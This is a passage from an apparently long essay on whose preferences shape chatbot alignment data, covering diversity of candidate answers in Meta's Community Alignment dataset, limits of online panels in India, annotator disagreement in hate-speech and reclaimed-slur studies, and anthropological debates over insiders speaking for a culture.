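The study's more important result, which doesn't depend on these scores, is that people's choices can't reveal a preference missing from the answers they are offered. Suppose a member of X, the invented community from the wedding example, thinks guests should give cash, but the two answers on her screen recommend a vase and a lamp. Her click records only which of those two she chose. The score for cash never enters the Bradley–Terry formula, and recruiting a thousand more members of X would not change that. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a chatbot about a loss and would like it to affirm their faith. If every candidate answer is secular, their choice can't show this.

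Developers usually produce candidate answers by running a model several times with some randomness, and each run tends to return the same kind of reply. On the survey's prompts, averaged across models, only 15% of four-answer sets produced this way contained a traditional answer, and 30% contained a survival answer. Zhang and colleagues then asked a model to write all four answers in a single response and make them "represent diverse values". Traditional answers appeared in 60% of these sets and survival answers in 53%, although the instruction mentioned neither. When the answers are written together rather than in separate runs, the model can avoid repeating itself, so including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. Zhang and colleagues call this negatively correlated sampling.

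The researchers tested whether this matters for training by assembling three sets of candidate answers to the opening messages that PRISM participants had typed. GPT-4o served as the annotator. In one version of the test, it always picked the answer it judged most traditional, so its choices were far more consistent than any person's would be. The researchers first trained two Llama models on the chosen answers, then tuned them on GPT-4o's choices with direct preference optimization. The table shows how often GPT-4o judged a tuned model's replies more traditional than the original model's, with 50% meaning no change.

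| Source of the candidate answers | Smaller Llama | Larger Llama |
|---|---|---|
| One model, separate runs | 49% | 50% |
| PRISM's original answers, from 21 models | 56% | 53% |
| One model, four deliberately different answers | 81% | 82% |

An annotator with fixed, extreme views had almost no effect when the answers were alike and a large effect when they differed. Using 21 models barely helped, because their answers leaned the same way. So the data probably missed some of what PRISM's 1,500 participants thought, however well Kirk and colleagues had recruited them.

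The method has limits. GPT-4o chose the answers and graded the results, using a short definition of traditional values that mentions religion, deference to authority and national pride. A tuned model might satisfy that definition with a caricature. Two in five sets still had no traditional answer. Llama also still writes the four answers, so a custom missing from its training data will not appear in them, however varied they are. In an earlier pilot with about 200 people per country, participants could write their own answer if none of those offered was suitable. Community Alignment has no such option, but annotators explained their choice in 44% of comparisons, and some of these explanations may show what was missing.

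### Who supplied the released comparisons

Community Alignment contains 233,319 comparisons, two thirds of them in languages other than English. Annotators worked in two waves in 2025 and earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. They started with prompts supplied by Meta, then wrote their own. For the first message of each conversation, they chose among three deliberately different answers and a default. For later messages, they chose among four different answers. Their instructions were to rely solely on their own opinion and ignore what the company or other people might value, so the data record the annotators' own preferences, as in PRISM.

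Meta asked the platform for people who resembled each country's users of generative AI in age, gender and education, and its general population in ethnicity. Matching users is defensible because chatbots affect them most directly, but it leaves out people who avoid chatbots, including any who do so because the answers don't suit them.

Inviting the right mix of people did not guarantee that they would take part. Annotators over 55 needed help with the software by video call. Even after a second wave aimed at missing groups, 69% of the Indian annotators were men. Zhang and colleagues then used an algorithm for choosing citizens' assemblies to select a balanced subset in each of the five countries, leaving out 1,388 people.

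| Country | All annotators | Balanced subset | Aged 55 or over, in subset | Post-secondary graduates, in subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 703 | 575 | 8% | 73% |
| France | 505 | 225 | 17% | 79% |
| India | 1,192 | 775 | 6% | 74% |
| Italy | 531 | 290 | 16% | 71% |
| United States | 672 | 350 | 18% | 77% |

In these subsets, each group's share falls within five percentage points of the target for age, gender and ethnicity, except that people over 55 in France and Italy are up to ten points off. Zhang and colleagues also planned to balance education but gave up. Crowdworkers already tend to be more educated, and this project also required every annotator to know some English, because the instructions were in English and the platform's staff needed to check the written explanations. Even annotators who judged answers in Hindi had to be able to explain themselves in English. Zhang and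 colleagues acknowledge that the data may not represent places where people speak no English.

### Who an Indian online panel leaves out

The YouGov survey has a better claim to represent India, because it matched respondents on education and region, and half of the Indian respondents read the questions in Hindi. Zhang and colleagues say little about how YouGov found these respondents, but Reuters Institute's *YouGov Research Methods* describes the company's usual method. People join its panel through advertising and partner websites, and YouGov draws a sample that resembles the population on chosen traits. It then weights the answers. If women over 60 are 5% of adults but 1% of respondents, each one's answer counts five times. A later Reuters Institute account, also titled *YouGov research methods*, specifies that the weighted results are meant to represent all adults, including those without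 internet access, so women over 60 who are online also stand in for those who are not.

This is a bigger assumption in India than in France. Business Today (2026) reports an industry estimate of 958 million active internet users in India, which leaves 579 million people, or 38% of the population, offline. Suppose that 70% of Indians who are online prefer answer A and only 40% of the others do. The true national figure would be 0.62 × 70 + 0.38 × 40, or about 59%, but an online survey would put it near 70% whether it sampled 3,000 people or 300,000. Weighting by age, gender and region would close the gap only if those traits explained it. It would not correct the error if people who are offline live differently from online neighbours of the same age.

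Pollsters who work in India often concede the point. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, uses YouGov for its yearly online survey of news habits. Its *Methodology* for 2025 describes the Indian data as representative of "younger English-speakers and not the national population", because an online survey can't reach other groups representatively. The *Methodology* for 2026 repeats the warning. Respondents could choose Hindi in both years, but the vast majority chose English. Meta's survey reached many more Hindi readers, so the warning doesn't fully apply to it.

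Ipsos, another polling company, cautions in its *AI Monitor* that its Indian results reflect higher social classes and a more urban view. It gives a similar caution about Brazil in its technical note, which SME Channels reprints in *The New Nerve Centre of Hope*. YouGov offers clients a "nationally representative sample" of Indian adults through its *India National Omnibus*, but describes the sample in *Click, ship, repeat*, its 2025 report on shopping, as urban.

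Language narrows the pool further. Tamil, Telugu and Bengali each have tens of millions of speakers, but those who don't read Hindi or English comfortably could not take part in Meta's survey, and neither could people who cannot read. It seems fairest to treat the Indian sample as a good cross-section of Indians with internet access who read Hindi or English, which is still a very large population.

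### What a random draw offers

These complaints apply to online panels, not to sampling in general. In a probability sample, researchers start from a nearly complete list of households or districts and select from it at random, so that everyone has a known chance of selection. A village head can't put forward a relative, a university can't send its best students, and a developer can't keep looking until it finds someone agreeable. People whom community leaders find embarrassing are as likely to be selected as the leaders are. If a third of a country rejects a custom, about a third of the sample will too, whereas a panel of respected elders might never mention the disagreement.

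Chance selection also lets researchers calculate how far off their results may be. For a simple random sample of n people, a percentage near 50 has a margin of error of about 98/√n points, which is 3.1 points for 1,000 people and 1.8 for 3,000. The size of the country hardly matters, so a sample of 3,000 is about as precise for India as for Italy. Real surveys are somewhat less precise because interviewers visit clusters of neighbours, who tend to resemble one another. Statisticians express this loss as a design effect. With a design effect of 2, a sample of 3,000 is only as precise as a simple random sample of 1,500, and the margin grows to 2.5 points. Pew Research Center's *Country-Specific Methodology* (2025) lists the margin of error and design effect for each country surveyed. The views of an expert or community representative have no margin of error, and the Reuters Institute says that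 no conventional one can be computed for an online panel, since nobody knows what chance each person had of joining.

In India, such a survey means sending interviewers to people's homes, as Pew Research Center did in spring 2026 for *India and Pakistan*. Collecting the hundreds of thousands of comparisons that developers want this way would be slow and expensive. Agarwal and colleagues instead used people who had already answered the Integrated Values Survey, which uses national samples and mostly face-to-face interviews. They selected 100 people from each of 20 countries, balanced on sex, age and education. Language models then turned each person's answers into everyday dilemmas, each with one reply that fits the person's stated values and one that doesn't. This produced about 500,000 preference records.

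Researchers trained a small Llama model on data from one country at a time and compared its replies with that country's scores on GLOBE, a separate study of cultural values. Training on survey answers reduced the average distance from the country's GLOBE scores by 28% for India and 16% for Japan. Training on Community Alignment brought a moderate improvement for India and none for Brazil. When people on Prolific compared the two kinds of tuned model, Indian participants picked the one trained on survey answers as more typical of their country with a probability of 62%. Brazilian participants showed no clear preference.

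This is some evidence for starting from a proper sample, but the comparison favours PLURAL. Its records isolate values, while Community Alignment's annotators were also reacting to length, tone and usefulness. GLOBE's scores come from middle managers, who are not a cross-section of India. No survey respondent saw the answers that PLURAL lists as preferred, and a woman who told an interviewer that family matters more to her than leisure may not want a chatbot to lecture her about it. Agarwal and colleagues start from representative people but rely on language models to predict what those people would choose. They also faced the familiar shortage of participants when they looked for human judges, because Prolific had too few people in Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They couldn't recruit representative samples in the other three countries either, so they asked judges to report a norm instead, by choosing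 the reply more typical of values commonly held there.

### Groups too small to count

Even a perfectly representative sample includes few members of a small minority. A group that makes up 1% of a country supplies about 30 of 3,000 respondents, and a percentage based on 30 people has a margin of error of 18 points. Reducing that to five points would take about 384 members of the group, which would require a national sample of about 38,400. Researchers can instead recruit extra members of the group and give their answers less weight in the national total, but someone then has to decide in advance which minorities deserve extra recruitment.

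Census matching can still leave out small groups. In Community Alignment's balanced subset for Brazil, two of the 575 people (0.3%) are indigenous, though the country has hundreds of indigenous peoples. The subset would have met its five-point margin with no indigenous people, and the same is true for any group whose target share is below 5%.

Matching also balances a sample only on the traits it uses. Official figures on ethnicity are scarce or missing in India, France and Italy, so Zhang and colleagues used substitutes. They classed Indian annotators as Indo-Aryan, Dravidian or other, categories based on language families. They did not match on caste or religion, so the Indian subset could be almost entirely upper-caste and Hindu and still count as balanced. In France the categories are immigrant and non-immigrant, so Portuguese and Vietnamese immigrants can fill the same quota.

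## Do members of a group judge alike? Offensive language and reclaimed slurs

A quota treats people who share a trait as interchangeable. This does more harm the more the members of a group differ in their judgments. Meta's survey found wide variation within each of its five countries, but its scores were too noisy to show how much of the variation was real. Research on offensive language offers a better test because several people usually rate the same text, so researchers can check whether two Nigerians agree more often than a Nigerian and an Indian do.

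### Differences between countries

For *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) built CREHate, a set of 1,580 English social media posts. They recruited 1,061 annotators in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States, all nationals who lived in their own country and had spent most of their lives there. Five people from each country marked each post as hate speech or not, and the majority's answer became that country's label. The labels from all five countries matched on only 56.2% of the posts.

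Panels of five would often disagree even if nationality made no difference, so that result doesn't show a deep cultural divide by itself. To measure this baseline disagreement, Lee and colleagues repeatedly drew two panels of five at random from each post's 25 annotators, regardless of country, and compared the majority labels.

| Two panels of five annotators | Posts given the same label |
|---|---|
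| Australia and Britain | 83.7% |
| Two random mixtures of all five countries | 81% |
| Average pair of countries | 78.8% |
| Singapore and South Africa | 74.0% |

On average, two national panels disagreed on 21% of posts, and two random panels disagreed on 19%. Lee and colleagues stress that random panels would rarely produce a difference this large, so nationality matters. But it adds only about two percentage points to disagreement that comes mostly from differences between individuals. The true effect is probably somewhat larger, because the random panels mixed nationalities. A better benchmark would be two panels from the same country, which would take ten annotators per country for every post.

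Singapore differed most from the others. Lee and colleagues connect this with an index of cultural distance, on which Singapore and South Africa are far apart and Australia and Britain are close. But the Singaporeans were the only annotators recruited through the platform Tictag, so some of the difference could come from who uses it.

Two of the researchers examined 400 of the posts on which countries disagreed. The most common reasons they identified were sarcasm and annotators' own opinions on divisive topics. A few posts required local knowledge, such as a joke about the repeal of "377A", Singapore's former law against sex between men. An American who shares all of a Singaporean's values may still misjudge that post because they don't know what it refers to. One well-informed Singaporean could resolve that kind of error, but finding out how offensive the country considers the joke would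 require asking more than one person.

For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, which they grouped into eight regions. All participants had to read and write English well. Each person rated the offensiveness of 40 online comments on a five-point scale, then answered a 36-item questionnaire on how much they valued care, equality, proportionality, authority, loyalty and purity. The researchers used the questionnaire answers to sort participants into six clusters of people with similar moral values, regardless of where they lived.

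Agreement among people from the same region was between 0.09 and 0.14, on a scale like that of Krippendorff's alpha, compared with 0.09 to 0.11 between people in a region and people outside it. The difference was largest in sub-Saharan Africa (0.14 against 0.10), while people in the region around China agreed with each other no more than with outsiders. Agreement varied more across groups of people with shared morals. It was 0.18 in one moral cluster, higher than in any region, but 0.07 in another, lower than in any region.

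These scores are low partly because of how the comments were chosen. Half of the 4,554 comments were drawn from those that had probably divided an earlier set of annotators, and another 40% mentioned a religion, gender or sexual orientation. People would agree more about an ordinary sample of comments. The comments that mentioned social groups also divided the regions most. One of them complained about transgender athletes and blamed feminism. Most raters in the Arab, Latin American, North American and Oceanian groups found it offensive, and most in the other four regions did not. North Americans and Arabs may have had quite different reasons for objecting. The design guaranteed only three raters per region for each comment, so one person could have decided the majority in a region.

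Participants could also say that they did not understand a comment. People in North America, Oceania and Western Europe did so about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and the region around China. Americans probably did not find American-style internet comments harder to follow than Chinese participants did. Some participants in the regions with the lower rate may have guessed rather than admit confusion. If so, their guesses account for part of what looks like a regional view of offence.

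### Three raters for a country

Small panels are a more serious problem in *DIASAFETY-CC*, a 2025 study by Ajayi, Arcan and Buitelaar. Three Nigerians and three Indians relabelled 1,095 exchanges from DIASAFETY, an existing dataset that labels chatbot replies as safe or unsafe. All six were unpaid volunteers with a university degree, and four lived outside their country of birth. Volunteers living abroad had to have left within the past five years.

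In the original dataset, 46% of the replies were labelled unsafe. The new raters' combined label was unsafe for 88%. The gap was widest for replies that expressed or tolerated a biased opinion, where the unsafe share rose from 44% to 99%. This may be because the raters treated silence as agreement. In their written reasons, they often objected that a chatbot had failed to challenge a user's prejudice, even when its reply was polite. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that some cultures approve of confronting bad behaviour where others would expect tact.

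This is possible, but the comparison has several problems. The combined label counted a three–three tie as unsafe, which raised the unsafe total. In two categories, which contain just over half of the exchanges, software produced the original labels and people checked only a sample of 200. Those categories therefore compare six people with a classifier, not Western with non-Western raters. The same team had also given each of the six training and feedback, which could have taught them to apply the rules strictly.

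Agreement among the raters gives further reason to doubt that three people can represent a country. Fleiss' kappa, a measure similar to Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.42 among the three Indians, 0.19 among the three Nigerians and 0.32 among all six. Nine of the 15 possible pairs of raters include one person from each country, so these figures suggest that a Nigerian rater typically agreed more with an Indian than with another Nigerian. Three different Nigerians might easily have produced a different "Nigerian" label for many of the exchanges.

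### Insiders on reclaimed slurs

Country is a broad category, and people might agree more if they belonged to a smaller group and judged something that directly concerned it. A good test is reclaimed slurs, which are insults that some members of the targeted group now use among themselves out of affection or pride. Moderation software often removes posts containing them as abuse, and a common remedy is to have members of the group label the posts.

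Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) selected 300 posts for *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, 100 for each of three words: the n-word, the f-word (the slur for gay men) and the b-word. They recruited annotators through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, which are professional networks for people in the field. Each annotator chose a word that their own community had reclaimed and judged, among other things, whether each use was derogatory and whether they would want a moderation system to report it. They answered first as if the author of the post belonged to the group, then as if the author did not.

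The study gives conflicting numbers of annotators for two of the slurs. Twenty-one people completed the task, six of them for the n-word. One passage gives six for the f-word and nine for the b-word, and another reverses these. The first version is almost certainly correct, because Chance and colleagues count missing answers out of 3,600 each for the n-word and f-word and 5,400 for the b-word. Those totals match six, six and nine people each answering six required questions about 100 posts.

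The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for some of the questions.

| Question | f-word | b-word | n-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this use derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Report it, if the author is an insider? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Report it, if the author is an outsider? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |
| Overall figure | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.06 |

The overall figures appear to be averages over seven questions, including an optional one that many people skipped. Agreement on the individual questions is more informative, and it is still low. Insiders often disagreed about whether a post was an insult at all.

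The alpha of −0.06 for the n-word is harder to interpret, because alpha can be near zero even when people agree almost completely. If each annotator would report 95 of 100 posts, with the five exceptions scattered at random, any two annotators would give the same answer about 90% of the time. Alpha would still be about 0, because people who say yes to nearly everything would agree that often by chance. Something like this may have happened here, since both people interviewed about the n-word thought that only Black people should use it. They may have shared a clear norm and differed only over a few odd posts.

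Other disagreements arose because annotators weren't shown who wrote the posts or the conversations around them. One person took a post about wanting "a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense. Some posts with the f-word were about cigarettes, and one with the b-word was about a dog. Chance and colleagues also gave annotators no training, reasoning that people in AI already understood the work. Friends reading the same posts in a group chat would know who wrote them and would presumably disagree less.

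Membership was sometimes unclear. One interviewee, a trans person whom the study counted as an insider, did not reclaim the f-word and regarded it as a word for cisgender gay men. Another had grown up in Nigeria, where the n-word was less common than other slurs. Asking people on a form whether they are Black or queer would reveal neither fact.

Six or nine people are enough to show that insiders can disagree, but not to estimate how much a community disagrees. Chance and colleagues did not aim for a representative sample or claim that their results generalise. Their recruits had similar work and probably similar education, so a broader sample might well have disagreed more. No outsiders labelled the posts, so the study cannot show whether insiders agree with one another more than outsiders would. Insiders may still be better judges than outsiders, even if they are far from unanimous.

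One comparison suggests that their shared knowledge was useful. Chance and colleagues compared the annotators' answers with scores from Perspective, a widely used tool from Google's Jigsaw unit that rates comments for abuse. For posts with the n-word, the tool's score differed from the share of annotators who would report the post by an average of 0.42 if the author was Black, and by only 0.14 if not. The tool in effect scored every post as if an outsider had written it, while the annotators, though they disagreed about particular posts, together distinguished between Black and non-Black authors.

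### What membership says about one person

Groups can differ in their overall judgments even when membership is a weak predictor of any one member's judgment. Suppose X and Y, the invented groups from the wedding example, are the same size, and 60% of X and 40% of Y find a certain joke offensive. The table compares this 20-point gap with the much larger gap in the groups' views on cash gifts.

| | The joke | Cash at weddings |
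|---|---|---|
| Share saying yes in X and in Y | 60% and 40% | 90% and 20% |
| Two people from the same group disagree | 48% | 25% |
| Two people from different groups disagree | 52% | 74% |
| Correct guesses about one person, group unknown | 50% | 55% |
| Correct guesses about one person, group known | 60% | 85% |
| Share of variance that membership explains | 4% | 49% |

The last row is calculated from the variance of a yes-or-no answer, which is p(1 − p), where p is the share saying yes. For the joke, the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 over everyone and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 within each group, so membership accounts for 0.01 of the 0.25, or 4%. Two members of X disagree about the joke almost as often as a member of X and a member of Y. For cash gifts, membership predicts a person's answer well. Whether a member can represent a group therefore depends on the question, and judgments of offensiveness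 seem to be more like the joke.

Inferring an individual's view from a group's average is called the ecological fallacy. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether demographics improved a model's predictions of how each person would rate a comment, rather than calculating a share of variance. Their data contained 111,780 ratings of online comments as toxic or not, by 5,002 Americans. The basic model learned from each annotator's other ratings. A second version also had a component for each gender, age group, level of education or sexual orientation. A third had the same components but assigned people to groups at random.

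The real groups gave no significant advantage. For women, the basic model scored 62.2 out of 100, the version with real gender groups 62.3 and the version with random groups 62.4. For men, the basic model did slightly better than both others. This was a demanding test because the basic model already used each person's ratings of other comments. Gender adds little to the predictions once those ratings are available, but it might still help predict how someone with no earlier ratings would judge a comment.

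*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether knowing a person's demographics helps predict how they will rate a text. The researchers combined five American datasets in which 2,614 people had rated texts for offensiveness, politeness, intimacy, sentiment or safety. They trained a language model to predict each person's rating from the text alone, or from the text and the person's age, gender, race and education. Another version received an ID number instead of demographics, which let it learn each person's rating habits. For people whose other ratings the model had seen in training, demographics helped somewhat and the ID number helped much more. For new people, demographics made almost no difference.

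Demographics helped predict the ratings of people the model had already seen, but not of new people, because they mostly served to identify individuals and taught the model hardly anything about groups. If a dataset contains only one Asian man in his sixties with a graduate degree, a model can use that description to identify him and predict his ratings from his earlier ones. The gains were largest for people with a unique combination of traits, and there was no consistent gain for people whose combination was common.

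Other analyses had similar results. *Who and What?* (2026) examined one of these datasets, on offensive Reddit comments, and found that no annotator trait had a clear effect by itself. Most of the effects came from the wording of the comments, although age did change how people responded to hateful words. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) also found that labels on tweets varied mainly with the tweets' content, and that gender had no significant effect.

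The two studies by Orlikowski and colleagues used only data from the United States, so they provide little evidence about differences between countries. The data also concern people's own reactions, not their knowledge of what is acceptable in their society. A Nigerian and her brother may disagree about whether a joke offends them and still agree that nobody should tell it in front of their grandmother. Anthropologists have long argued about how widely members of a society share such knowledge, and ratings of offensiveness do not settle the question.

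### Why small gaps can still matter

A small average gap can hide a large one on the comments that matter most. Suppose a group rates 100 comments, of which 95 are about football or the weather and five attack the group. If its members judge the 95 as everyone else does but are 60 percentage points more likely to find the five offensive, the average gap is only three points. A statistician might reasonably call the effect of membership negligible, although the people under attack would disagree.

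Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Goyal and colleagues in which annotators from some groups, including LGBTQ people, tended to rate attacks on their own group as more toxic than other annotators did. Orlikowski's team used data on toxicity in general, and they expect group information to help more with comments about those groups. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found that annotators' ethnicity and gender consistently contributed to polarised ratings of toxicity and hate speech, even when a dataset had few annotators from some groups.

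*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026) divides a person's rating into a baseline that everyone shares, a shift associated with their demographic profile, and a remainder peculiar to the individual. The shift can vary from text to text. In one example from D3CODE, most raters found a comment inoffensive, but a Japanese annotator was offended. A model trained to estimate the shift predicted this because the topic was historically sensitive in Japan. A shift like that would almost disappear in an average over thousands of comments.

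A group's overall view can be clear even if its members are hard to predict. In the example of the joke, a randomly chosen member of X has a 60% chance of finding it offensive. The chance that a majority finds it offensive is 65% in a sample of three members and about 98% in a sample of 101. Large samples of both groups would therefore reliably show that X objects to the joke and Y doesn't. With only three people from each group, as in DIASAFETY-CC, the result would often be wrong.

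Some developers might hope to have a language model answer as a member of a group instead of recruiting people. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested this in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, using 23 openly available models to rate politeness, intimacy and offensiveness. With no demographic profile in the prompt, the models' ratings best matched those of White and college-educated annotators. Adding a profile tended to move the models' ratings closer to those of majority groups and further from those of minority groups, so the method worked worst for the people developers would most want to simulate.

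Occhipinti and colleagues compared whole distributions of ratings, because an average can conceal disagreement. In one case, four men and four women rated a comment that criticised politicians for controlling women's bodies. Both groups had the same average, but all the men chose 2 or 3 on the five-point scale, while two women found the comment not offensive at all and one found it very offensive. A large model given a woman's profile assigned "not offensive at all" a probability of 84%, although only half the women had chosen that rating.

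### What training does with disagreement

Developers have to decide what to do when annotators disagree. In the tuning experiment by Ali and colleagues, about three people rated each of 1,761 replies, and the raters disagreed on 85% of the replies. On average, men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

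Models tuned on the ratings of liberal, White and female participants scored slightly higher than those tuned on the ratings of the contrasting groups, but they may not have been better. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the models' answers, and Ali and colleagues validated its scores against experts' judgments. If GPT-4o-mini has the leaning that Occhipinti and colleagues found in other models, it would tend to give higher scores to answers that White, educated people like. A model tuned on Black participants' ratings could then score lower for emotional awareness but suit Black users better. The experiment shows that a model changes depending on whose ratings it is tuned on, but not which group's model serves its own members best.

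Ali and colleagues also trained models on the same toxicity ratings after resolving disagreements by five different methods. The table shows how much each method reduced the toxicity score of the models' answers.

| Treatment of disagreement | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| Take the majority's rating | 0.158 |
| Use one person's rating | 0.146 |
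| Keep only unanimous cases | 0.039 |

Keeping only the unanimous cases worked worst, which is unsurprising because raters disagreed about 85% of the material, so most of it was discarded. Majority voting did little better than using a single person's rating. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that suppressing it weakens training.

Averaging complicates this because it worked about as well as keeping every rating, even though it does not preserve a minority's view. An average of 3 might mean that everyone chose 3 or that the group was split between 1 and 5. An average does reflect how strongly people felt, however. If two people find a reply harmless and a third finds it extremely toxic, the third rating raises the average but does not change the majority vote. The benefit may therefore come from letting strong objections count. That benefit was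 lower toxicity overall, and the experiment did not test whether people in the minority were happier with the result.

### When several answers are acceptable

Ratings on a scale at least let annotators like more than one answer, whereas the usual comparison between two answers makes them reject one. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, examined what such comparisons leave out in Malaysia. They give the example of a question about when the country became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia was formed only in 1963, when Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore joined. Someone from Sabah might have good reason to prefer 1963, and a Malaysian who preferred 1957 might still accept 1963.

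Chua and colleagues recruited people from Malay, Chinese, Indian and indigenous backgrounds, and 20 remained in the final sample. The study used 107 prompts based on Malaysian online discussions, each with three answers from different language models. Three participants judged the answers to each prompt. They marked each answer as acceptable or not in the Malaysian context, and could accept all three or none. The instructions also asked for their personal judgment, so the results mix participants' own preferences with their views of what is acceptable in Malaysia.

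For 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two answers were acceptable to a majority of the three judges. If Chua and colleagues had kept only the most popular answer, they would have discarded another that most judges accepted. For example, when someone asked about using Malay in a private company, all three judges accepted practical advice about corporate life, and two also accepted an answer about the language's place in national identity. For 44 prompts, answers tied for most popular, so choosing one would have been arbitrary.

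The 79% is almost exactly what accepting answers at random would produce. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If they had done so at random, at least two of three judges would have accepted a given answer 72% of the time, and about 80% of prompts would have had at least two such answers. The participants' written reasons suggest that they did not choose at random. But the count cannot show that the discarded answers represented distinct cultural perspectives, as Chua and colleagues propose. Many may simply have been competent answers to the same question.

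Chua and colleagues cite better evidence of division from a 2024 national youth survey by the Malaysian polling organisation Merdeka Center. Young Malaysians were split almost evenly over whether to keep special privileges for Malays and indigenous peoples, with 49% in favour and 48% preferring equal treatment. Among young Malays, 73% wanted to keep the privileges, while 65% of young people in East Malaysia wanted equal treatment. Three judges assigned at random, as in this study, could all come from the same side of such a divide.

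A reward model gives two equally popular answers about the same score, so it does not literally delete the second most popular answer, though Chua and colleagues' description might suggest that it does. The loss comes later, when training exaggerates a slight lead, as it did with the wedding gifts. If 55% of Malaysian annotators chose 1957 and 45% chose 1963, and these were the only possible answers, training with the same weak drift penalty (β = 0.1) would produce a chatbot that says 1957 about 88% of the time.

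## What anthropologists argued about insiders speaking for a culture

Anthropologists have long relied on informants, people who describe their own society to researchers. The Malaysian judges in *Hidden Consensus* did much the same job when they told researchers which answers were acceptable in their country. An anthropologist might spend a year or two in a place, learn most of what she knows from a handful of informants, and then publish a book on how a whole people marry or trade. From the 1970s to the early 2000s, anthropologists and sociologists argued over who should write such books. Some held that insiders, people who count as members of the society described, could speak for it with an authority no visitor had, while others doubted that anyone could speak for a whole society.

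### How visitors became the authorities

In *On Ethnographic Authority* (1983), James Clifford, a historian of anthropology, traces how visiting researchers came to be accepted as authorities on other cultures. At the end of the nineteenth century, ethnographers (people who write descriptions of a society after living in it) had no clear advantage over missionaries and colonial officials, some of whom had lived in the society far longer and spoke its language better. The missionary Robert Codrington, who wrote *The Melanesians* (1891) with the help of indigenous translators and informants, believed that real understanding began only after about ten years. By the mid-1930s, anthropologists in Europe and America largely agreed that sound knowledge came from university-trained researchers doing intensive fieldwork, which seldom lasted more than two years.

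Bronisław Malinowski did much to bring this about with *Argonauts of the Western Pacific* (1922), his study of ceremonial exchange in the Trobriand Islands, off New Guinea. He included 66 photographic plates and a dated list of the exchanges he had witnessed. Clifford sums up the appeal to the reader as "You are there, because I was there." When a colonial magistrate contradicted Malinowski about how Trobrianders understood fatherhood, Malinowski dismissed the magistrate's view as that of a police court. Later ethnographers could take the reader's trust for granted. Godfrey Lienhardt introduced his book on the Dinka of Sudan with one sentence saying that he had worked among them for two years between 1947 and 1950.

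An author who had done fieldwork had the chance to learn about a culture, but readers could rarely check whom he had asked or whether those people agreed with one another, because finished books mostly left informants out. The anthropologist Dennis Tedlock complained that published accounts omit the conversations of fieldwork. An all-knowing narrator explains what "the natives" think, and readers must turn to a separate volume of "native texts" to hear one of them speak at any length.

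Readers of a sentence beginning "the Dinka believe" can't tell from the phrase whether it rests on two hundred Dinka or two. Datasets can obscure their informants in the same way. In DIASAFETY-CC, for example, three volunteers' verdicts become the "Nigerian" label. Ajayi and colleagues did at least report how many raters they had and how little the raters agreed, while many ethnographers reported less about their informants.

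### Keesing on invented pasts

By the 1980s, many of the peoples anthropologists had described were publishing their own accounts, often as part of campaigns for land or independence. Roger Keesing, an anthropologist who had worked with the Kwaio of Solomon Islands for 25 years, thought much of what these accounts presented as ancestral was new. In *Creating the Past* (1989), he argued that leaders across the Pacific were creating myths of an ancestral way of life because such myths were politically powerful.

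Some of his examples were customs that governments had encouraged. After independence, state institutions in Melanesia gave powers to "paramount chiefs", and such chiefs then appeared in places that had never had hereditary rank. In colonial Fiji, British officials and Fijian chiefs had created a national "Fijian custom" based on one region's practices. When he wrote, chiefs were using it against the country's Indian population and a rising Fijian middle class.

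In 1984, at the University of the South Pacific, Keesing met Polynesian students and staff who saw mana, or spiritual power, as central to a heritage that all Polynesians shared. But in many languages of western Polynesia, the noun *mana* refers only to thunder, lightning and other weather. He concluded that scholars such as Edward Handy had read a cosmic philosophy into Polynesian religion, and that Polynesians had later absorbed it from the scholars' books. If an informant learned a custom from a textbook, her agreement with the textbook is weak evidence that it is right. People who recruit annotators face the same risk, which is probably greatest when the annotators are educated.

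Keesing also asked who was doing the inventing. In Melanesia, the people who celebrated custom at festivals and state ceremonies often belonged to a Westernised elite and had never lived in the villages whose dances they presented. He compared the cultures they displayed to specimens in jars. Their versions of the past featured harmony and reverence for nature, and tended to omit warfare and the power of chiefs over commoners and of men over women.

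He didn't want scholars to speak for the culture instead, and wrote that Pacific Islanders should put less faith in them. Australian land-rights law, for instance, had adopted an anthropologist's theory that local groups inherit land through the male line, so Aboriginal people who didn't fit the theory could lose their claims. He also didn't think there had once been a pure version of each culture. Long before Europeans arrived, conquering chiefs had invented genealogies that connected them to the gods, and chiefs and commoners lived by different accounts of the same society. If so, even a perfectly informed elder in 1750 could have given only one of several versions.

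### Trask on who may define Hawaiians

Hawai'i was one of Keesing's examples. He wrote that Hawaiians had lost most of their tradition many decades earlier and had to reconstruct it, and that political myth allowed them to deny how much was gone. He also argued that land could become such an important symbol in the Pacific only because invaders had taken it.

Haunani-Kay Trask, a leader of the Hawaiian sovereignty movement who directed the Center for Hawaiian Studies at the University of Hawai'i, replied to Keesing in *Natives and Anthropologists* (1991). In a passage quoted by Friedman (2001), in *History, Political Identity and Myth*, she placed anthropologists, and Keesing in particular, among the colonisers because they sought to take from Hawaiians "the power to define who and what we are". Her objection would stand even if Keesing had his facts right. When a government or a court believes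 a foreign professor over Hawaiians about what is Hawaiian, Hawaiians lose control of a definition that affects their land and their rights.

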